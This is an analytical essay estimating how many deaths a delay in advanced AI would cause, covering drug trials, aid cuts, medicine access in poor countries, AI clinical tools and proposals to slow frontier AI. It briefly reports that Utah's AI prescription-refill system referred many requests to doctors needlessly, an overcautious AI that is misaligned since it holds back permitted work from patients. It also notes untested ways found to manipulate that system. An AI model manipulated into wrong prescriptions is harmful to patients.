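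No trial has shown that a drug lengthens the lives of healthy people. Rapamycin extends the lives of mice, and in PEARL, a trial of the drug in humans, 114 people completed 48 weeks of treatment or placebo. The drug did not significantly change the main outcome, the amount of fat around their organs. Some participants gained muscle or reported less pain, but the trial was too small and too short to show whether anyone would live longer.

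The CALERIE trial asked some of its roughly 220 healthy adults to eat 25 percent fewer calories for two years, and they achieved about half that reduction. Researchers later estimated from blood samples that the diet had slowed the pace of aging by 2 to 3 percent on one measure, but two other measures of biological age showed no significant change. Nobody can say whether the diet slowed aging without knowing which measure best predicts how long people will live.

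Trials can avoid this problem by counting new cases of disease. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, was designed to follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and record how many developed conditions such as cancer, heart disease or dementia. A trial like that takes most of a decade to plan, run and analyze, however quickly someone invents the drug.

### Why proofs come faster than cures

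In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. This is good evidence that AI can supply the ingenuity Amodei's forecast requires. It is much weaker evidence of how fast medicine will improve, because mathematics needs no experiments. An AI working on a proof can try an idea, find the mistake and start again within minutes, and a computer can check the finished proof. Drug development is slower because researchers must wait to see how treatments affect patients, such as how their lungs are after a year on a drug.

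Amodei's main reply is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A simple calculation supports him. In rich countries, about 2 percent of 70-year-olds die each year. To detect a drug that cut their death rate by a tenth, a trial would need to record about 2,800 deaths, which means following some 30,000 people for five years. If the drug cut the death rate in half, about 65 deaths would be enough, and a trial could reach that number with 1,500 people in three years. (Both figures assume an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.)

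He also cites the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months but, he thinks, could have approved in about two. He expects very effective drugs to need about a year in all. But the vaccines were unusually easy to test, because the virus was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated volunteers fell ill within months. Testing whether a drug prevents dementia in healthy 60-year-olds would take much longer, because most of those who would develop dementia without the drug would not do so for another 15 years or more.

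Computer simulation might replace some tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that AI could predict whether a drug is toxic, choose the right dose and stand in for part of the control group. These methods would reduce the cost of a trial and the number of volunteers more than its length. For example, a simulated control group could have replaced the 17 patients who took a placebo in the rentosertib trial, but the other patients would still have needed 12 weeks of treatment.

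A reliable early sign of success (a surrogate endpoint) would save more time. If a blood test could show within a year that a drug slows aging, trials would not have to follow participants for decades until they died. AI might find such a test by studying stored blood from people whose later health is already on record. But a drug could improve the test result without improving health. Researchers would have to check for this by comparing test results with later health in people who took the drug, so the first treatments for aging would probably face long trials even if later ones did not.

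The number of trials could also become a bottleneck. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs by October 9, a rate of about 60 a year. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026) puts the average cost of taking a drug through trials at more than $1 billion. At that price, approving ten times as many drugs would cost over $600 billion a year, nearly twice what the world's drug companies now spend on research and development. Better predictions would help by keeping bad drugs out of trials. If the success rate in phase 2 rose from 40 to 80 percent, companies could find twice as many promising drugs with the same number of trials, although testing each drug would take as long as before.

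Approving more drugs would not reduce deaths in proportion, either. The three latest drugs on the FDA's list treat a rare hormone disorder, abnormal bone growth, and herpes sores in people with weak immune systems. Doctors may also be slow to prescribe a new drug when others are available. Deucravacitinib went on sale for psoriasis in 2022 with high expectations, but pharmaphorum reports that it brought in only $291 million worldwide in 2025. A cure for a fatal disease would surely be adopted faster than a new psoriasis pill, though, and Amodei thinks medicine does better than most fields at getting its inventions into use.

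Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human failings and existing laws and institutions are bigger obstacles than he allows. Amodei partly conceded this in 2026 by calling for reform. AI could help design better clinical trial rules, but legislators and regulators would still have to adopt them.

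### What forecasters expect

Surveys show wide disagreement about when AI will be good enough at science to have such a large effect on deaths. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91 percent of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The staff know the technology well, but they chose to work on it and many will profit from its success.

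Even a Nobel-level discovery can take a long time to help patients. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and two of them won the Nobel Prize for it in 2020. Regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment in late 2023, for two inherited blood disorders.

Outside experts expect the most capable AI to arrive much later than Amodei does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports estimates of when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. If trials took as long as they do today, a drug that such an AI invented in its first year would reach patients in the mid-to-late 2050s.

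AI may advance faster than these forecasts predict. The same panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person three to four hours. By December, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The arrival date affects how much harm a delay would do mainly because fewer of the people now alive would still be alive to benefit from a cure in 2055 than in 2035.

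### Deaths prevented in the first decade

The table gives a rough range for the number of deaths AI would prevent in the first ten years after advanced AI arrives, depending on how soon its treatments might reach patients. The estimates assume that 65 million people a year would die without AI, and that the share of deaths prevented rises steadily from the year the first important treatments come into use. The last column shows how many more people would die within the same ten years if AI arrived a year late.

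| Pace | First important treatments in use | Share of deaths prevented by the end of year 10 | Deaths prevented in ten years | Extra deaths in those years from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | after 8 years | 1% | 0.65 million | 0.5 million |
| Middle | after 5 years | 5% | 8 million | 3 million |
| Fast | after 2 years | 25% | 65 million | 15 million |

In the slow case, AI finds good drugs quickly but trials take as long as they do now. In the middle case, the drugs have large effects and regulators let companies test them in about half the usual time. In the fast case, the most effective drugs get through trials in about a year, as Amodei hopes. His full list of cures would prevent even more deaths. If half of all deaths were avoidable by the tenth year, the total prevented would be about 130 million.

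A defensible estimate is therefore that advanced AI would prevent between just under one million and about 65 million of some 650 million deaths. The lower half of that range fits the evidence from drug development better, because AI has yet to shorten human trials or raise success rates in phase 2. The upper end can't be ruled out, since no one has tested drugs from an AI as capable as the one Amodei describes. Reaching the upper end would also require the treatments to get to most of the world's patients within a few years, including those in poor countries.

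## Whether the gains would reach the poorest people

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse-off favors an earlier launch, on the assumption that poor people would share in the benefits. One reader of Piper's essay doubted that they would, pointing out that medicine can already cure many of the worst diseases, but the people who have them often can't pay. If they can't afford cures developed with AI either, a delay would do them little harm.

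Even if cures reach poor countries late, that alone doesn't reduce what those countries lose when AI is delayed. Suppose AI produces a cure in 2035 and the cure takes ten years to reach rural Chad, so patients there receive it in 2045. If advanced AI comes a year late, they receive it in 2046, and the people the cure would have saved in 2045 die. Chad loses a full year of the cure's benefits, as a rich country would, but the loss comes ten years later. Many of the dead would be young children who aren't born yet, so a count limited to people now alive would miss them.

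If Chad has no clinics able to give the treatment before 2050, patients there will wait until 2050 whether scientists find the cure in 2035 or 2036, so the year's delay would not harm them. Such a delay matters only where everything else needed for treatment would be ready before the cure. But AI might also help Chad get clinics sooner, for example by making the country richer, and then delaying AI would delay the clinics too.

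### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Malaria kills many children whom a mosquito net would have protected, so preventing these deaths doesn't require a new discovery. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that providing one net costs about $6. The money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 saved a life for about $5,500 on average.

The sums are small compared with spending on AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* forecasts that the biggest American AI companies will spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure this year. At GiveWell's cost per life saved, 1 percent of that would save about 1.4 million lives, although the cost would rise as charities ran out of places where nets do the most good.

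Governments have recently been spending less on such programs. In 2025 the United States canceled most of the programs of USAID, its foreign aid agency. The Center for Global Development (2025) estimated that this could cause up to 500,000 to 700,000 additional deaths a year. Forecasters writing for the magazine Asterisk expected cuts to five programs to cause between 483,000 and 1.14 million deaths in one year.

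CIDRAP's *USAID defunding could lead to 14 million deaths worldwide from infectious diseases* describes a study with a much higher estimate of 14.1 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. That is about 2.5 million a year, roughly four times the Center for Global Development's figure. The study's estimate of aid's effect is based on past death rates in countries that received different amounts of it, so it may include some improvements that had other causes.

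Other donors have cut back too. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), published in The Lancet Global Health, projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 (range 6.2 to 12.6 million) if aid from all donors keeps falling as it has been, and 22.6 million under severe cuts.

For comparison, in the middle case for AI's effect on medicine, a one-year delay leads to about 3 million more deaths worldwide within ten years. Even the milder projection for the aid cuts has three times as many deaths in about half as many years, almost all of them in poor and middle-income countries. This suggests that for many of the poorest patients, lack of money is a bigger obstacle than lack of science, and faster AI progress would do little for them unless it also changed how much money reached them. It is not an argument for delaying AI, since a pause would not restore the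 aid.

### How long new medicines have taken to arrive

Poor countries would have had some earlier medicines sooner if scientists had invented them sooner, but for others the date of invention hardly affected when they arrived.

The first hepatitis B vaccine went on sale in the United States in 1982. In 2000, only about 30 percent of the world's infants were getting the full course. Coverage rose above 80 percent by 2015, largely because prices fell and Gavi, an alliance founded in 2000, began to pay for vaccines in poor countries. If scientists had finished the vaccine a year later, in 1983, most African infants would probably still have received it at about the same time, because a lack of funding was holding up their vaccination.

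HIV drugs are a harder case. From 1996, combinations of three drugs made the infection survivable in rich countries, but they cost over $10,000 a year per patient. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them. By then the Indian company Cipla had offered a generic version for $350 a year, and two new funders, the Global Fund and the American program PEPFAR, were starting to buy treatment on a large scale. About five million Africans were on the drugs by 2010. Campaigners had won the low prices and the funding by pointing to patients in rich countries who were staying alive, so a later discovery would have delayed the campaign too, though perhaps not by as long as the discovery itself.

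American children began receiving a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia, in 2000. Poor countries waited about a decade, partly because the first version didn't protect against some strains common in Africa. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to buy improved versions, which gave companies a reason to build enough factories. Nicaragua started using one of these vaccines in 2010, the same year American regulators approved it.

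| Product | First use in rich countries | Use in poor countries | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1982 | Wide use in the 2000s | Lower prices and money from Gavi |
| HIV combination therapy | 1996 | Millions of patients by 2010 | Generic drugs and foreign aid |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | 2000 | Wide use in the 2010s | Donors' promise to buy improved versions |
| Lenacapavir for HIV prevention | 2025 | First doses in 2025, wide use still to come | Planning and funding before approval |

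The shortest wait so far was for lenacapavir, an injection that gives nearly complete protection against HIV for six months. Eswatini received it in November 2025, five months after American approval (Health Policy Watch, *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*). The head of Gilead, which makes the drug, told the Associated Press that lenacapavir was the first new HIV medicine to reach sub-Saharan Africa in the same year as its American approval (Newsday).

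In those first deliveries, Eswatini and Zambia got only 500 doses each (The Public's Radio's *A breakthrough drug to prevent HIV*). South Africa received its first shipment in April 2026 but planned to start injections only in June (allAfrica's *South Africa Receives Lenacapavir, but Rollout Is Delayed*).

By July 2026, nearly 66,000 people in nine African countries had started on lenacapavir. aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026) has a higher number in its headline, but the 191,620 doses it refers to seem to have been shipped to the countries, with many still unused. Eswatini's rollout had stalled for lack of supply, and health workers there were holding back 10,000 doses for patients' next injections. Mozambique had 77,000 new HIV infections in 2025 and had started fewer than 10,000 people on the drug. The Clinton Health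 Access Initiative (2026) projected that more than 600,000 people in ten countries would start in 2026. To reach that number, clinics would have to enroll people roughly five times as fast as they did between April and July.

Cheaper generic versions should help. Gilead has licensed six companies to make them royalty-free, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *LEN PrEP Flash Market Update* (2026) reports an agreed price of $40 per person per year for the injections. The drug's US list price is about $28,000. The Global Fund (2026) has invited manufacturers to submit their versions for a quality review so that it can buy them sooner.

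If AI invented a product like lenacapavir, delaying AI by a year would probably delay the product's arrival in poor countries by most of a year. Lenacapavir reached them quickly because it is easy to give, its price is low, and donors had planned for it before regulators approved it. Someone would have to arrange a low price and early donor planning for each new AI cure, however, and the donors who helped with lenacapavir include the government that made the largest aid cuts. A gene therapy that needed a specialist hospital would take far longer to reach poor countries, and inventing it earlier might not make it arrive any sooner.

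### What higher incomes do for survival

AI could also save lives in poor countries by making people richer. People with more money eat better, drink cleaner water and can pay for a doctor, and their governments can afford more nurses. The demographer Samuel Preston showed in 1975 that life expectancy rises steeply with income in poor countries and levels off in rich ones. But he found that higher incomes explained only about 10 to 25 percent of the rise in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rise came from changes that helped people at any given income, such as vaccines, antibiotics and mosquito control.

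In 1996 the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated that a 10 percent rise in a country's income eventually lowers infant deaths by 2 to 4 percent. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises developing countries' potential growth from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year, which would make incomes about 8 percent higher after ten years than without AI. If all deaths of children under five respond to income as infant deaths do, a rough calculation suggests that the higher incomes would prevent a little over 2 percent of them, or about 110,000 a year. Delaying that growth by a year would mean about 110,000 more child deaths in total.

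In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, with half of that growth coming from the spread of new technologies and half from better economic decisions made with AI's help. At that rate, an economy becomes six times as large in ten years. By the same calculation, there would be 35 percent fewer child deaths by the tenth year, and a one-year delay would lead to about 1.7 million more child deaths, fifteen times as many as in the World Bank's scenario.

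No large economy has ever grown that fast for a decade, and Amodei doesn't claim such growth would happen by default. He is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent cures, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way. He is more hopeful about health, and thinks perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

Growth also saves fewer lives when most of the income goes to a few people. Equatorial Guinea became rich on oil in the 1990s and 2000s, but its children still die at rates typical of much poorer countries.

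### How growth from AI could reach poor countries or pass them by

Some of AI's economic benefits would reach people who never use it. If AI helps companies make cheaper medicines, seeds or solar panels, anyone who buys them gains. Migrants who earn more in a booming rich country could send more money home, but they would send less if robots took their jobs on building sites and in kitchens. Governments that grow richer could also give more aid, but they don't always. Total aid reached a record $250.3 billion in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, and then fell even though the donors' economies were still growing.

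People in poor countries can also use AI directly. The World Bank argues that they stand to gain a lot because they have so few experts. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), it says that AI could let them do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Bank's own optimistic scenario, which adds less than one percentage point to annual growth.

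In two examples, AI has so far produced useful but modest gains. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor available by text message produced nearly a year's worth of extra learning in eight months, for about $5 per student. In Kenya, a WhatsApp assistant gave small business owners advice on stock and marketing, but only businesses already doing well benefited.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could leave developing countries worse off. Countries such as South Korea and China escaped poverty by selling goods made with cheap labor. If machines can do the same work for less, companies have little reason to build factories in Ethiopia or Bangladesh, and the profits go to the countries that own the machines. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI may reduce the need for natural resources, which many poor countries depend on selling.

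Early evidence on how AI affects outsourced work is mixed. The World Bank cites a report from a large freelancing website that outsourcing to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025, with the largest drops in work that AI does well. It also cites studies that found AI increased outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others that found no effect.

Few of the poorest people do work that generative AI could automate or assist. The World Bank considers 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries open to automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which also counted jobs that AI might assist, found that AI could affect 26 percent of jobs in low-income countries and 60 percent in advanced economies. A chatbot won't replace a farmer in Malawi, but for the same reason it does less to raise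 her income. Her children may also find fewer office or factory jobs to move into.

Even where AI creates work, most of the profit can go elsewhere. Some Kenyan workers who labeled data for leading AI models earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023, when the legal minimum was about $1.20.

In the World Bank's optimistic scenario, growth in advanced economies triples, from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year, so poor countries catch up much more slowly than they would without AI. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calls this danger *The Next Great Divergence*. Its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, Philip Schellekens, told reporters that AI was ushering in "a new era of rising inequality between countries" after 50 years of narrowing gaps (Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025)). The UNDP still expects AI to add around two percentage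 points to annual growth once it is widely used.

Greater inequality between countries does not necessarily mean more deaths. A family whose income rises by 8 percent is more likely to keep its children alive, even if incomes in California double. Poor countries would still lose something from a delay in both the World Bank's scenario and the UNDP's. A delay would help them only if AI made them poorer than they would otherwise have been, which is Korinek and Stiglitz's worst case.

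### Who uses AI now

AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. Lower-income countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, electricity after 40 years, and computers and the internet after 20. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, half of its traffic came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank. The UNDP counts 1.2 billion AI users after three years, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries.

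Most of those users live in middle-income countries such as India and Brazil. The World Bank gives the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025:

| Country income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper middle | 5.8% |
| Lower middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

These percentages understate the gap because they leave out people with no internet connection. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so 0.7 percent of internet users there is about two in every thousand people. Low-income countries account for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use, and 2.2 billion people worldwide are offline (World Bank, *Small AI, Big Impact*, 2026). Claude use is also uneven, and is about four times as high per working-age person in high-income countries as in middle-income ones (World Bank, *From predictions to practice*).

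More recent figures show generative AI use growing in both rich and poor regions, with the gap between them widening. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of the year, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products and adjusts them for countries where other companies' devices are more common, so they are probably least reliable where people mostly use cheap phones.

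A farmer doesn't need an AI account to benefit from an AI-designed vaccine. Low use of AI matters more for benefits that depend on local people working with it, such as better schooling, better-run businesses and better medical care.

### AI in clinics with few doctors

If AI could do some of the work of the doctors that poor countries lack, clinics there would be ready for new treatments sooner, and a delay in AI would do their patients more harm. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) cites an estimate that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already seen a health worker. Better advice might save some of these patients even if no new clinics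 were built.

The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training instead of a doctor's degree. Penda added AI Consult, a tool that reads what clinicians type into its electronic records and warns them of possible mistakes. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, published a comparison of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

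Fewer errors may not mean healthier patients, so Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favored the AI group, but chance could easily explain it. The plausible effect of the AI ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

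The tool improved the clinicians' notes and treatment plans, and the researchers found no sign that it harmed anyone. It did not change how often clinicians gave antibiotics to patients with a fever or how well they diagnosed malnutrition in children. Only six patients died during the trial, far too few to show an effect on deaths. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

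Even a small benefit could be worthwhile because the tool is cheap. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, while patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, the researchers' central estimate, the model would cost about $8 per failure prevented. That figure excludes the cost of computers, electronic records and the staff to maintain them, which many rural clinics lack. Penda regularly checks its clinicians' work, so the tool may have had less to correct there than it would elsewhere.

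Clinicians often disregarded good advice. In a review of 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, experts considered 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models available now. A newer model would probably give better advice, but clinicians who ignore correct warnings from GPT-4o may well ignore them from a newer model too.

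Other trials have mostly measured intermediate steps rather than patients' health. Clinics in Bangladesh that used AI to check eye photographs for damage from diabetes screened almost 40 percent more patients a day, according to the World Bank. In Rwanda, patients who got their results from such a system were 30 percent more likely to go for follow-up care than those who waited for a human to read the images. These systems are useful where specialists are scarce, but they prevent blindness only if a patient can then get treatment.

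Local conditions can also make a good tool nearly useless. An Indian government assessment found that software for reading chest X-rays detected tuberculosis more accurately than radiologists did and cost less. When health workers in Nigeria used similar software at temporary screening camps, it found only eight more cases than asking about symptoms did and made screening much more expensive. Another AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in rich countries.

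Few studies test whether AI improves patients' health in poor settings. Researchers cited by the World Bank searched more than 280,000 papers and found nearly 10,000 on health programs that use AI. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and health workers in a poor setting, and just 17 of those measured its effect on patients' health, the amount or quality of care, or its cost.

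## Whether slowing the most capable models must delay the benefits

The tool in Penda's clinics ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and slower progress at the frontier now would not take it away. A slowdown delays only the benefits that need AI nobody has built yet, so it causes fewer deaths if existing models and specialized systems can do more for medicine.

The earlier example, in which a year's delay causes 9.3 million deaths, assumes that medicine without advanced AI would prevent 10 percent of deaths. If existing and specialized AI raised that share to 18 percent, the delay would cause 4.3 million deaths. Nobody has measured how much such AI could raise the share.

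### What AlphaFold did and could not do

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known specialized AI system in biology. A protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs can attach to it, but finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2020, scientists had worked out about 170,000 structures. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on them, and for many proteins its predictions were nearly as accurate as experimental results. In 2022, DeepMind released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

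AlphaFold helped Matthew Higgins's group at Oxford, which had spent years studying a protein that the malaria parasite needs to spread through mosquitoes. The group's own images were too blurred to show the protein's exact shape. Combining them with AlphaFold's prediction gave a clear picture, which helped the researchers decide which parts of the protein to put in a vaccine.

AlphaFold couldn't predict whether the vaccine would protect anyone. It also can't identify which protein to target in a disease, and a poor choice of target is a common reason drugs fail in phase 2. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules, but that mostly speeds up the search for molecules, which AI has already shortened.

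Specialized systems can also be dangerous. One reader of Piper's essay warned that a model as good with virus genomes as GPT-4 is with language would threaten civilization. A slowdown meant to prevent engineered diseases might therefore have to cover some of the tools biologists most want.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing how much routine medical work existing AI can do. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signaled that it wouldn't intervene. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a pilot in which its AI reviews refill requests for 191 common drugs. The AI can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle addictive drugs.

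Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended a refill in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had supported 97 percent of the recommendations. The AI referred the other 28 percent of requests to a physician, and the physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of those cases. That means about 9 percent of all requests went to a doctor needlessly, and about 2 percent got a recommendation that neither reviewer supported. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic.

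The AI can't examine patients. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that, unlike a pharmacist, it can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request may be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A more capable model would have the same problem unless someone gave it the measurements.

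After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorize every refill. In the second phase, the company will check only 10 percent of cases. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to be suspended. Officials answered them in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The pilot continued, but the state removed one drug from the list and arranged for outsiders to check the company's data.

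Doctors seem to have kept reviewing every case because officials wanted more evidence first, not because the model was weak. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so a better model could hardly have scored higher on that test. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had left most measures of benefit to later phases. Outside testers had also found possible ways to manipulate the system.

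A second pilot, from Nolla Health, lets AI write first prescriptions, but only for acne creams and similar treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. Sara Gerke, a law professor, points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the FDA could still require a review.

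Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and attributes about 30 percent of the problem to obstacles such as cost or running out of refills. If he is right, those obstacles account for about 37,500 deaths a year. Automatic refills would prevent only some of these deaths, since they don't make drugs cheaper, but they don't require a new frontier model.

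### Expert-level AI in the laboratory

Finding new treatments is harder than renewing old ones, and general models have begun to help with that too. In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a system in which several copies of its Gemini 2.0 model propose, criticize and rank scientific ideas. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. His team had spent about a decade finding the answer, which was still unpublished. Two days later, the system ranked the same answer first among its hypotheses.

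The co-scientist couldn't do the experiments. It generated several plausible explanations, and Penadés knew which was right only because his team had already tested it. Critics pointed out that an earlier paper by the team contained an important clue. Even so, a scientist who started with the right idea could have saved years, and current models are far better than Gemini 2.0.

This suggests a compromise in which companies hold general AI near the level of top human experts for some years and use it heavily in medicine while others work on safety. Much of Piper's argument would still apply, because it depends largely on how many AIs could do research at once, and a company could run millions of expert-level copies without building a much smarter system. Laboratory work would then be the main limit on progress, as it might be with superintelligence too.

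How much a slowdown delays the benefits depends heavily on the level at which companies stop. Lifland wants them to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate a longer slowdown. That would hold AI at roughly its present level, before it can do everything a top medical researcher does. "Expert level" is hard to define, since today's models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations but can't run a laboratory by themselves. A limit based on mathematics might already rule out today's models, while one based on laboratory work would allow much stronger ones.

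### Aguirre's proposal for tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an indefinite version of this compromise, lasting at least until people can build something stronger safely. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) argues for building "tool AI" instead of AGI and superintelligence. Aguirre classifies systems by whether they are autonomous, general and highly capable. An auction bot is only autonomous, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of these features are more useful but need careful management. He would ban full AGI, which has all three.

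The chapter *Engineering the future* still allows human-level general systems, and larger systems made of simpler parts that people can monitor. People would make the important decisions. Where a system acted alone, its developers would have to state the probability of failure and justify that estimate. Aguirre hopes mathematical proofs could eventually guarantee, for example, that a person can always switch a system off. Programmers can already prove simple facts about short programs, but proving that a large AI will stay under control also requires a precise definition of control. The AI best able to help with those proofs may be the kind of powerful general model he wants to restrict.

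Aguirre thinks medicine would lose "surprisingly little", because biologists and chemists with powerful tools could do much of what AI scientists would do. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits, whereas rushing could kill everyone.

"Almost everyone" is accurate if the wait is short. At current death rates, about 8 percent of people now alive will die within ten years, and roughly a quarter within thirty. His argument is stronger if future generations count, because they would make up most of the beneficiaries however long the wait was.

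### Whether progress would still seem fast

Amodei makes a more modest claim about pacing, that "progress will still seem fast." This is plausible because AI development has been speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. If the whole industry had doubled its pace, companies could slow down by a third and still improve their models a third faster than in 2025.

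But people who die waiting for a cure gain nothing from AI advancing faster than it did in 2025. Slowing the most capable models causes fewer additional deaths when something other than AI is holding up treatment. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year, and AI has already supplied 300 promising ones. If AI stopped supplying drugs for a year, hospitals would still have enough to test. Patients would be worse off only if the delayed drugs were better than those already waiting, or if the delayed AI would have helped hospitals run more trials.

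### Benefits that may need frontier models

The AI systems that do medical research are mostly general models, which is the strongest reason to doubt that medicine can be spared from a slowdown. Google built the co-scientist by giving Gemini, a general model, a set of roles and access to scientific literature. A limit on how capable Gemini may become would therefore also limit the co-scientist. This supports Barnett's view that slowing dangerous AI would slow medicine too, though only for abilities above the limit.

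Limits on computing can also affect specialized systems. Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban training that uses 10^24 operations or more. AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10^21, far below that limit, but ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took slightly more than 10^24. Unless regulators made an exception, the treaty would ban training another model with as much computing as ESM3, even though neither ESM3 nor AlphaFold 2 could replace a human researcher.

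Customers and investors pay for data centers largely because they expect better models, and some of the same computers can run medical research. If a halt drove investors away, scientists might have less computing power. Competition at the frontier also makes older abilities cheaper, which matters to clinics like Penda's. Aguirre expects companies to move the money into smaller, more specialized systems, and thinks tool AI would still be an enormous industry.

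AlphaFold's history partly supports both sides. Google paid for it mainly with advertising profits, years before chatbots earned much. But DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI, and the company might never have assembled such a strong team just to study proteins.

A critic of the AI companies suggested spending their research money directly on aging instead. The critic estimated that the industry was spending about $200 billion a year on AI research, while longevity research received less than $10 billion. Another commenter replied that humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Slowing AI also wouldn't shift the money to aging research, since investors who expected to profit from AI have no obligation to fund biology.

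Aging may be the hardest problem to solve with existing tools. AlphaFold could learn from 170,000 known protein structures and check its answers against them. No similar collection shows which treatments make people live longer, because each result takes decades. A much smarter AI might understand the biology well enough to need less data, or it might still depend on the same slow experiments. Nobody knows which, and the answer greatly affects how much harm a delay would do.

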